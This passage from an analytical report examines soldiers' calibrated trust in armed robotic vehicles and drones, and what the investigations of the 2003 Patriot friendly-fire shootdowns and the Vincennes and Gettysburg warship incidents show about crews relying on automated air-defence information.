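The 70–80% average covers several steps, from finding a target to attacking it, and three kinds of target: people, vehicles and four-legged robots. Soldiers may have wanted much more certainty before shooting a person than before pointing a camera at a vehicle. A fourth questionnaire compared strict and permissive rules of engagement but had only ten respondents, far too few to establish how the rules change the threshold.

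Mezzacappa and colleagues say their own questions were hard to read and did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. They recommend asking soldiers about a specific system after they have used it, so that the answers depend less on speculation.

### Armed vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020 the Army had a platoon operate armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson in Colorado. Brewer, Baker and colleagues followed eight soldiers who worked as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles, and four who operated two modified armoured vehicles from which soldiers commanded the robots (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, 2022). The soldiers trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

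Four crews then took part in live-fire gunnery. Evaluators scored them out of 100 on each of seven engagements, based largely on how quickly they dealt with the targets. A crew needed 70 to qualify.

| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
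| 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 69.8 | 98.5 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 cases. The average score was about 60 over the first two engagements and 90 over the last five. Three of the crews scored 100 on every engagement from the third onwards. The crews may have been learning, but the engagements were not identical (only the second was offensive), so some may have been easier. Crew 7, the least experienced, was slow to identify and engage targets and still scored zero on the last engagement.

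There were so few crews that leaving out crew 7 would raise the average total over the seven engagements from 568 to 658. An army that wanted to know how novices would manage these vehicles would have only one crew to judge from.

Trust was low despite the good scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the trustworthiness of their robotic vehicles at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. Brewer and colleagues also asked crews to rate, from 0 to 100, their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings. Operators' ratings averaged 26 and gunners' 51, but individual ratings varied enormously. The paper does not report trust after each engagement, so we cannot tell whether it rose as the scores improved.

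The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. The machine might not have done these tasks better, so this may only look like disuse. The vehicles had technical faults, their displays sometimes failed, and the Army had limited their speed in autonomous mode for safety. A crew being scored on time had good reason to drive manually. The high scores are weak evidence about the autonomous functions, because crews could do well by avoiding them.

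Distrust may also have spread within crews. The gunners thought poorly of the autonomous driving although they had not used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators had influenced them. An operator's warning is useful if the fault is real, but a crew that hears about one breakdown may keep avoiding a system after engineers have fixed it.

The trial tested how soldiers worked with armed vehicles. The crews were still responsible for finding and engaging targets, so it did not test whether they would let a weapon choose its own targets. Their reluctance to use automatic driving suggests they would have been at least as cautious about automatic firing. But a slow vehicle is a different problem from an unreliable weapon, and a crew that refused to let the vehicle drive itself might still use an autonomous gun against incoming drones.

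### Measuring calibrated trust

In 2023 the Department of Defense established a centre to measure calibrated trust in AI, as part of its work on autonomous weapons policy. The Armaments Center took responsibility for armed systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that they collected data from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
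|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with the armed robots expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used networked sensors, weapons and vehicles in platoon exercises |
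| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone or fired an armed four-legged robot |

During the programme's mock battles, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before and after training, after the platoon's missions and after the larger company missions. Researchers also recorded soldiers as they planned attacks, operated the systems and reviewed what had happened. The ratings and recordings could show whether trust changes after a failure and whether soldiers then use the drone differently.

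At the live-fire event, the researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones were meant to differ in how well they performed. This design is close to the right test of calibration, because it could show whether soldiers trusted a better drone more. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

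Existing trust questionnaires came mostly from research on civilians or on young personnel with little field experience, so the Armaments Center wrote its own with help from soldiers at West Point. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier fights beside. The questions covered tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, avoiding fratricide and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision.

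The researchers then ran a *factor analysis*, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, and found four groups. One concerned whether the system worked and followed the plan, a second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was puzzling because its positive questions about trust ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

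Comparing the weapon with a comrade may be part of the problem. Respondents to the earlier questionnaires did not regard autonomous weapons as possible teammates or substitutes for soldiers. A soldier could reasonably trust a drone to drop a munition on a marked target and still think it absurd to ask whether the drone would guard his flank. A score that combined his answers to both questions would hide this difference, which matters for using the drone well.

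The 2025 paper gives no trust scores or reliance rates because analysis was still under way. So far it shows how hard it is to measure trust in these weapons and how often the prototypes broke.

### From stated trust to use under fire

Soldiers at Fort Carson said they did not trust the vehicles and, consistent with that, did much of the work themselves. These findings describe the group, and Brewer and colleagues do not report whether the soldiers with the lowest trust switched to manual control most often. The study of the search for tornado survivors did compare each person's trust rating with their next action, and it found only a moderate relationship.

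Trust may matter less when people can see the target clearly. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects they saw. In simple scenes where people felt confident in their own view, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. An air-defence operator cannot clearly see an aircraft 50 kilometres away and may have little information apart from the label.

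Danger may also make soldiers more willing to fire than their survey answers suggest. One officer in Lushenko's survey would accept civilian casualties from a system that saved at least as many American soldiers. An officer answering in a classroom is weighing the lives of strangers, but during an attack the officer's own life may be among those the system saves.

The change could equally be towards disuse. Lushenko recounts that Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that American troops who coordinated air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire, although some drone operators disputed the findings. The troops seem to have wanted a person overhead most when the risk was greatest. These were stated preferences, but they make it hard to assume that fear will make soldiers more willing to rely on machines.

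Soldiers also act as members of a unit, so a lieutenant who would refuse an autonomous weapon on a questionnaire might still receive an order to switch it on. Conversely, Galliott and Wyatt expect that if the lieutenant distrusts the weapon, the platoon will probably ignore it or leave it behind, regardless of official doctrine. They base this prediction on the attitudes of trainees, none of whom had such a weapon.

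Both the Armaments Center and the laboratory that ran the Fort Carson research belong to the Army command that develops new equipment. The engineers who build the weapons also helped create the Armaments Center's tests. These ties give the researchers an interest in the result, and soldiers may be less frank with people who work alongside a weapon's designers. Respondents to the Center's questionnaires wanted commanders to have test results from "disinterested third parties".

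The researchers have nevertheless published many unflattering findings, including very low trust ratings, broken drones and a questionnaire that may not work. Their interest is easier to see in how they interpret distrust. Brewer and colleagues call some soldiers' trust "less than optimal" and expect better systems, training and practice to raise it. Better systems should raise it, but if training had done so while the displays were still failing, the soldiers' trust would have matched the vehicles' actual performance less closely, and the Army would have lost a useful warning about its vehicles.

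## Investigations of the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The soldiers at Fort Carson distrusted vehicles that kept breaking down, but the US Army had taught the Patriot crews who fought in the 2003 Iraq war to trust a weapon that seemed to work very well. In less than two weeks, those crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three people aboard.

The Army has kept its inquiry reports secret. The British published a summary of their inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot. Most public information about the crews comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human causes. He is the best-informed source, but he also has a position to defend because he had warned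 the Army about automatic mode in 1992.

### Why Patriot has an automatic mode

Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. According to Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University, a separate setting determines whether the crew or the computer identifies each track. An operator in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving a label that came from the computer.

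Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop the first wave of missiles in a nuclear war. Almost anything Safeguard detected at the edge of space would have been hostile, and a missile it missed could have destroyed a city. Both were reasons to fire without waiting for a person. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are easier to confuse.

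Automatic mode still suits defence against ballistic missiles, because people cannot follow those engagements quickly enough to direct them. Engaging aircraft takes more judgement, and Patriot's software was "brittle": it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. Automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

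### The lesson of 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used an upgraded Patriot in automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army considered it a triumph, but how well Patriot performed is disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public argument over two official Army studies and a critique by two MIT scientists.

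*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran, until the system failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Specialists had already written a fix but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot. He says it then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. He does not say by how much, and the Army may have had other reasons for these changes, such as cost. But by 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official guidance had changed to make automatic engagement the default.

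Even a perfect record against Scuds would have revealed little about how Patriot treats aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the Army's trust lacked specificity. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and later tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report, says this information did not reach operator training. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they had little chance of calibrating their trust.

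The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the van from which a battery fires and in the battalion's control centre. Its inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in its training and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

### The Tornado

The official account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

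At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Its *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, was not working. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know.

As the Tornado began to descend from about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried its IFF, got no reply and launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

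Patriot's computer already used the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query as one reason to label a track hostile, so a crew that took the missing reply as confirmation of that label would have counted the same evidence twice.

The board named eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. |
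| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a mislabelled friendly aircraft. |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. |
| Isolation of the battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a nearby battery. |
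| The battery's IFF | The crew did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault. A reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the engagement. |
| Routes | Planners had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries. |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading. |

A person probably authorised the shot that destroyed the Tornado. The inquiry summary states that the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, though they do not specify which incidents.

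The board said that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure seems more reliable, because the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery about the track, but ten seconds would have left time for little except accepting or rejecting the label.

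The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore probably have avoided the mistake without recognising the aircraft. But if the original classification had been correct, waiting could have killed them, so this one case does not show that crews should generally wait.

### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Hawley, whose account is the main public source for what followed, says they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

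On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to radar interference. Ding explains that when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create such "ghost tracks".

The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush.

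The interceptor's seeker then searched for the missile and locked on to an F-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles shot down his plane.

With the launchers on standby, the order to bring them to "ready" was the last human decision before a shot, and the man who gave it seems not to have realised this. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been harmless. Better training in recognising aircraft would not have helped, since Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. They needed to know which mode the weapon was in, or to have a reason to doubt the missile track.

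The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The order did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came. This looks like disuse imposed by an institution, since commanders who had trusted the system too much now gave up even the function it performed well.

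### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

US Patriot crews wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 of the 41,000 sorties flown. Because there were only nine real targets, those two errors made up 18% of the crews' 11 engagements, which is another example of the base-rate problem.

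The overall rate also combines two labels with different results. Nine of the ten shots at supposed ballistic missiles were at real ones, while the only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit a friendly aircraft. One shot is too few to estimate an error rate, but a crew with calibrated trust would have judged the reliability of each label separately.

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but the Patriot crew did not fire in one of them. In that incident, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his plane.

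### Was Patriot fully automated in practice?

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says that it never clearly defined the term and that officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses a stricter definition, under which a person has positive control when the decision to fire or hold fire comes from conscious problem solving and not from simply accepting the machine's recommendation.

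The Tornado shootdown fits the claim fairly well, because automatic mode would presumably have fired at the same track and the crew's approval changed nothing. But one shot cannot establish how much the crews contributed overall. That depends on how often they refused to fire at tracks the computer had mislabeled, which is not in the public accounts. According to Ding, pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them, yet almost all of them got home. Crews may have rejected many wrong labels, or the computer may seldom have applied them.

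Training was only part of the problem. The Ministry of Defence summary calls the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", so if their training was inadequate, the fault lay in what the Army taught them. The crew also lacked IFF codes and a proper link to headquarters. A better-trained crew in the same position might have waited or radioed the neighbouring battery, but its own screen would have shown no more information. Even a skilled crew can have only nominal control of a weapon if it lacks information.

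The F-18 shootdown supports Hawley's claim in a different way. While the launchers were on standby, people controlled whether Patriot fired. They lost that control because one of them misunderstood what his order would do. Hawley's claim is therefore a sound warning, but two shootdowns are not enough to establish it as a general rule.

### Can training make people reliable supervisors?

Hawley also says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army laboratory's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator has to stay alert through the boredom and then quickly understand a situation that the machine has been handling. Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to do this reliably. The experiments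 on long watches support the concern about staying alert.

His doubt that any training is enough is hard to reconcile with his calls for better training. If he is right, his own rule implies that every such weapon is fully automated in practice, whoever operates it. But the Patriot shootdowns cannot show that training is futile, because the Army had not tried the kind he recommends.

Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that a novice needs 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert. At 40 hours a week, even the lower figure would take more than two years. Besides time at a console, trainees need hard cases and a skilled coach who explains why each decision was good or bad. The estimates come from general research on expertise, so they are only a rough guide to how long a Patriot operator would need.

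Hawley points out that the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers have done dangerous work very reliably. But those crews probably get far more practice at their main tasks than a Patriot crew gets at judging real attacks. The most defensible version of his view is that training makes operators more likely to catch mistakes, but designers should not rely on them to catch every one.

He would keep automatic mode. He also warns against trusting the machine too little, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot.

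### What the Army changed

In Hawley's view, the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It increased oversight of firing decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to training, and trainees learned how to question the system's labels.

But by 2017, he says, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training. Most of the changes were additions to old courses, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making similar mistakes, especially in situations they had not practised.

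Hawley described one of these tests in 2007. The Army had revised Patriot's software. It also no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement, so it had added a control centre to the battalion, modelled on those of Navy warships. Even so, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent".

This evidence is useful because researchers were already watching when the mistakes happened and did not have to reconstruct them afterwards. However, the test unit's training had also gone badly, so the mistakes could have come from the new software, the poor training or both. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The officials' request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

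### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its rules. They compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system for warships, which has a similar range of modes and can also fire without human input. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

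The Army and Navy used similar machines so differently that it is hard to blame automation alone for the Patriot shootdowns. But the comparison does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. An Aegis crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the system had supplied correct information. The two services also defend different things in different places, and nobody has compared the share of tracked friendly aircraft that each shot down.

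The difference in doctrine may also be smaller than it looks. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns crews that IFF equipment may fail and tells them to seek more information. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A ship's crew following that instruction might well have fired at the Tornado too.

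### Software procurement

Ding argues that the most important decisions came years before the war. He says the Pentagon usually buys software by a "waterfall" method, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and the people who will use it try it only near the end. By then it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. If soldiers had tried the system earlier, they could have exposed confusing displays and unexpected faults while engineers could still fix them.

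He traces Patriot's problems to at least 1985, when its manufacturer, Raytheon, won a contract to modernise the software. Hawley also blames the waterfall method, so the two explanations overlap. He told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

The Tornado shootdown best supports this argument. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in training. Ding thinks software designed with more help from operators could have let crews adapt the criteria to the threat in Iraq. He accepts that the ghost track that led to the F-18's loss would have been harder to discover during development.

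Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information. This seems too pessimistic about the Tornado, because the board found that a delay in firing would probably have saved it. Better procurement would not have delivered the battery's missing radio equipment or repaired the Tornado's IFF.

His wider evidence is also limited. All three of his accident cases involve software whose users had little say in its design. He contrasts these with a program that helped the US Air Force plan flights out of Kabul in 2021. Engineers developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users, and it worked well, but scheduling aircraft is very different from deciding which ones to shoot down. A stronger test would compare two similar weapons developed in different ways.

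### Cause and hindsight

An inquiry is most reliable when it can trace a physical sequence of events. Patriot's computer would not have labelled the Tornado a missile if it had received a Mode 4 reply, so we can be confident that the faulty IFF mattered. The effect of training is harder to establish, because other crews had the same training and did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. Investigators would need to know how often those crews saw a similar label and how they responded.

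A list of contributory factors also cannot show how much each one mattered. The British board blamed both the Tornado's faulty IFF and the battery's missing Mode 1 codes. But if a power failure had disabled every IFF mode on the aircraft, the codes would not have saved it. The Defense Science Board admitted that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because, it said, he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board knew there was no ballistic missile, but the director had to consider that one might be about to land. To judge him fairly, the board would have to estimate how often the same evidence would appear with a real missile. If it often would, aborting the interceptor might have been the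 worse decision.

Hawley's description of the shootdowns as "incidents waiting to happen" could reflect the same bias. In his favour, he had written his warning 11 years earlier, and one of the Army's investigators said he had predicted everything that happened. But a warning that crews will eventually trust a machine too much could easily come true over 11 years of use. Hawley says that researchers can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often they will make them.

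The Army laboratory's study also began with a possible bias, because General Vane had already complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators. But in his 2007 report, Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much and traces their mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

Ding and Kahn et al. both draw on Hawley's work, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. The British board provides a better check, although it shared evidence with the Army's investigators. It also found that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system and fire early. The board had reason to blame the Americans, so its criticism of the British Tornado's equipment and instructions is more credible.

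## Investigations of two warship shootdowns, 1988 and 2024

US Navy crews have also fired on aircraft they mistook for attackers. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two of the Navy's own F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and another narrowly missed the second jet.

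Both ships had Aegis, which can fire without human input, but in both cases the captain decided to fire and the weapon did not choose a target on its own. The shootdowns are therefore evidence of how crews rely on information from a machine, and only indirect evidence of how they would use an automatic mode.

### What Aegis does for a ship's crew

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. It follows many ships and aircraft at once, combines what the radar detects with other data, and shows the result as tracks in the combat information center. Some of the crew there identify the tracks, while others talk to aircraft or manage the weapons. The captain has to combine their reports with the displays, and if he orders a shot, Aegis guides the missile.

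Gettysburg had two main automatic ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. One was IFF, the coded query that failed to identify the Tornado in 2003. The other was Link 16, a data network over which aircraft regularly send their identity and position.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that Aegis automatically sends the target an IFF query before any missile launch. If it receives a valid encrypted reply, it blocks the launch. This can stop the crew from firing on a friendly aircraft even if none of them has noticed the mistake. But if a fault loses the reply, the computer cannot distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy that never answered.

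### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Iran had recently based F-14 fighters there, so the crew had reason to expect one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the ship's recorded data with what its crew had reported.

| | Recorded data | What crew members reported |
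|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | Normal for a climbing airliner | Increasing, as in an attack |
| IFF | A civilian code | A military code linked to F-14s |

The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. His ship was exchanging gunfire with the boats and turning sharply to bring a working gun to bear. The crew radioed several warnings, which the airliner did not answer. Someone called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged this but then heard further reports that it was descending.

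Fogarty found that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. In his account, the report of a military code convinced key members of the crew that the aircraft was an F-14. One of them then misreported its behaviour because he unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment".

Nobody measured the crew's stress, so Fogarty had to infer its effect from their mistakes. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, is a rough comparison. Its captain followed the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat, partly because he thought an F-14 had little ability to attack a ship. Sides was not in the gun battle, so the fighting may explain why the captains of Sides and Vincennes judged the aircraft differently, but they might also have disagreed in calm conditions.

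The design of the displays suggests another explanation. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and it had tracked the airliner correctly. But the large screens in front of the captain did not show an aircraft's height. An operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive figures to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which is easy to get wrong during a gunfight.

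The IFF controls were also easy to misuse. An operator had to place a marker over an aircraft to query it, but the marker did not follow the aircraft. Investigators thought the operator may have left the marker over the airport for about 90 seconds and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Vincennes and Sides had each given the airliner a number, and when the ships shared data, the system kept the one from Sides. According to a later explanation, the number from Vincennes was then reassigned to a distant US Navy plane that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that plane's data instead of the airliner's.

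If that happened, some of what Fogarty attributed to distorted thinking may have been an accurate reading of the wrong track. Both explanations could be true, because people who expect an attack are less likely to question a figure that fits one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's report but also recommended work on the displays, and that work became part of the Navy's later research on stress.

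The Vincennes shootdown is a poor example of trusting a machine too much, because Aegis had the correct height, speed and civilian code. A crew that read and believed them would probably have held fire. The ship's equipment did pick up the misleading military code, but probably because an operator had pointed it at the wrong place.

### Gettysburg before the shootdown

Gettysburg's crew had nearly the opposite problem, because their equipment failed to identify friendly aircraft and they did not realise it. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown. Air Force Times reports that it is 152 pages long and that many of its conclusions, including those about discipline, are redacted. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, it was the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the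 same deployment.

The cruiser was responsible for air defence in a strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It was also the first ship to emerge from a controversial, years-long modernisation programme, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025).

The ships had little practice together. Before the deployment, the Navy cut a planned ten-day group exercise at sea to two days because it had too few ships to refuel the group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It entered the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the group launched its first strikes against the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking shipping.

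One strike group official told investigators that the short exercise had become a list of tasks to complete, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else. This may have been a greater loss than it appears from the number of days, because a crew can practise procedures on its own but needs other ships and aircraft to discover that data from them are not arriving properly.

Gettysburg also had no part in planning the strikes of 21 December. Members of its combat information center team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing's air defence plan had not reached every unit involved, and the commander responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved it.

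The Houthis then responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, later told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

### The two shots

By the time the last aircraft were returning, people on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A new watch was taking over in the combat information center. The crew also had to reduce radar coverage while the ship's helicopter landed. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, a surveillance plane that might have helped fill the gap, was faulty.

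The two Super Hornets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the ship's crew took them for cruise missiles. At 11.25 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time on 21 December, early the next morning in the Red Sea, the ship fired at the first jet. The jet's crew watched the missile climb and at first thought it was chasing a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them.

About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second jet approaching the carrier to land. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's pilot used his afterburners to try to outrun the missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

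The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to see that something was seriously wrong, after noticing friendly markings on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the group's battle watch captain, who oversees the fight for the admiral, did not order anyone to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing.

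That delay could not have caused the first shot, and someone would have had to give the order within about a minute to prevent the second. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation nevertheless found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. For most of the five minutes, the people at risk were the crew of the third jet and anyone else still in the air.

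### Why the missing signals misled the crew

Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. IFF had also broken down repeatedly, with faults that included showing old data and not displaying encrypted replies from friendly aircraft. The investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working, along with distractions on watch.

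An example with invented figures shows why this belief mattered. Suppose that one in five unidentified aircraft or missiles near the ship is hostile, and that hostile ones never give a friendly reply.

| State of the IFF equipment | Friendly aircraft whose reply does not appear | Chance that a contact with no reply is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Working well | 1% | 96% |
| Losing half the replies | 50% | 33% |
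| Not working at all | 100% | 20% |

An operator who thinks IFF is working well will treat a missing reply as very strong evidence that the contact is hostile. If the equipment has stopped working, the missing reply is no evidence, and the chance that the contact is hostile is still one in five. The screen looks the same in both cases. If the threshold for firing is 80%, an operator who wrongly believes IFF is working could reason correctly from that belief and still fire when the shot isn't justified.

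But Gettysburg's crew also believed that the friendly aircraft had landed. Suppose this led them to think that 95% of the remaining contacts were hostile. Even knowing that IFF had failed, they would then have been 95% sure that a contact was hostile, well above the threshold. Telling the new watch about the fault might therefore not have saved the jet unless it also led someone to ask whether all the aircraft were back. A working IFF system could have corrected both beliefs by showing a friendly reply.

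The watch on duty did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, which The Washington Times (2025) links to the change of shift. The new watch had the same difficulty as the operators Bainbridge describes, who have to take over suddenly.

Overtrust is also part of the explanation. Several people who stood watch on the ship told investigators that IFF often failed, and anyone who knew this should have given less weight to a missing reply, even without hearing of a new fault. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. It is not clear from the public accounts whether the people who identified the jets knew about the earlier failures.

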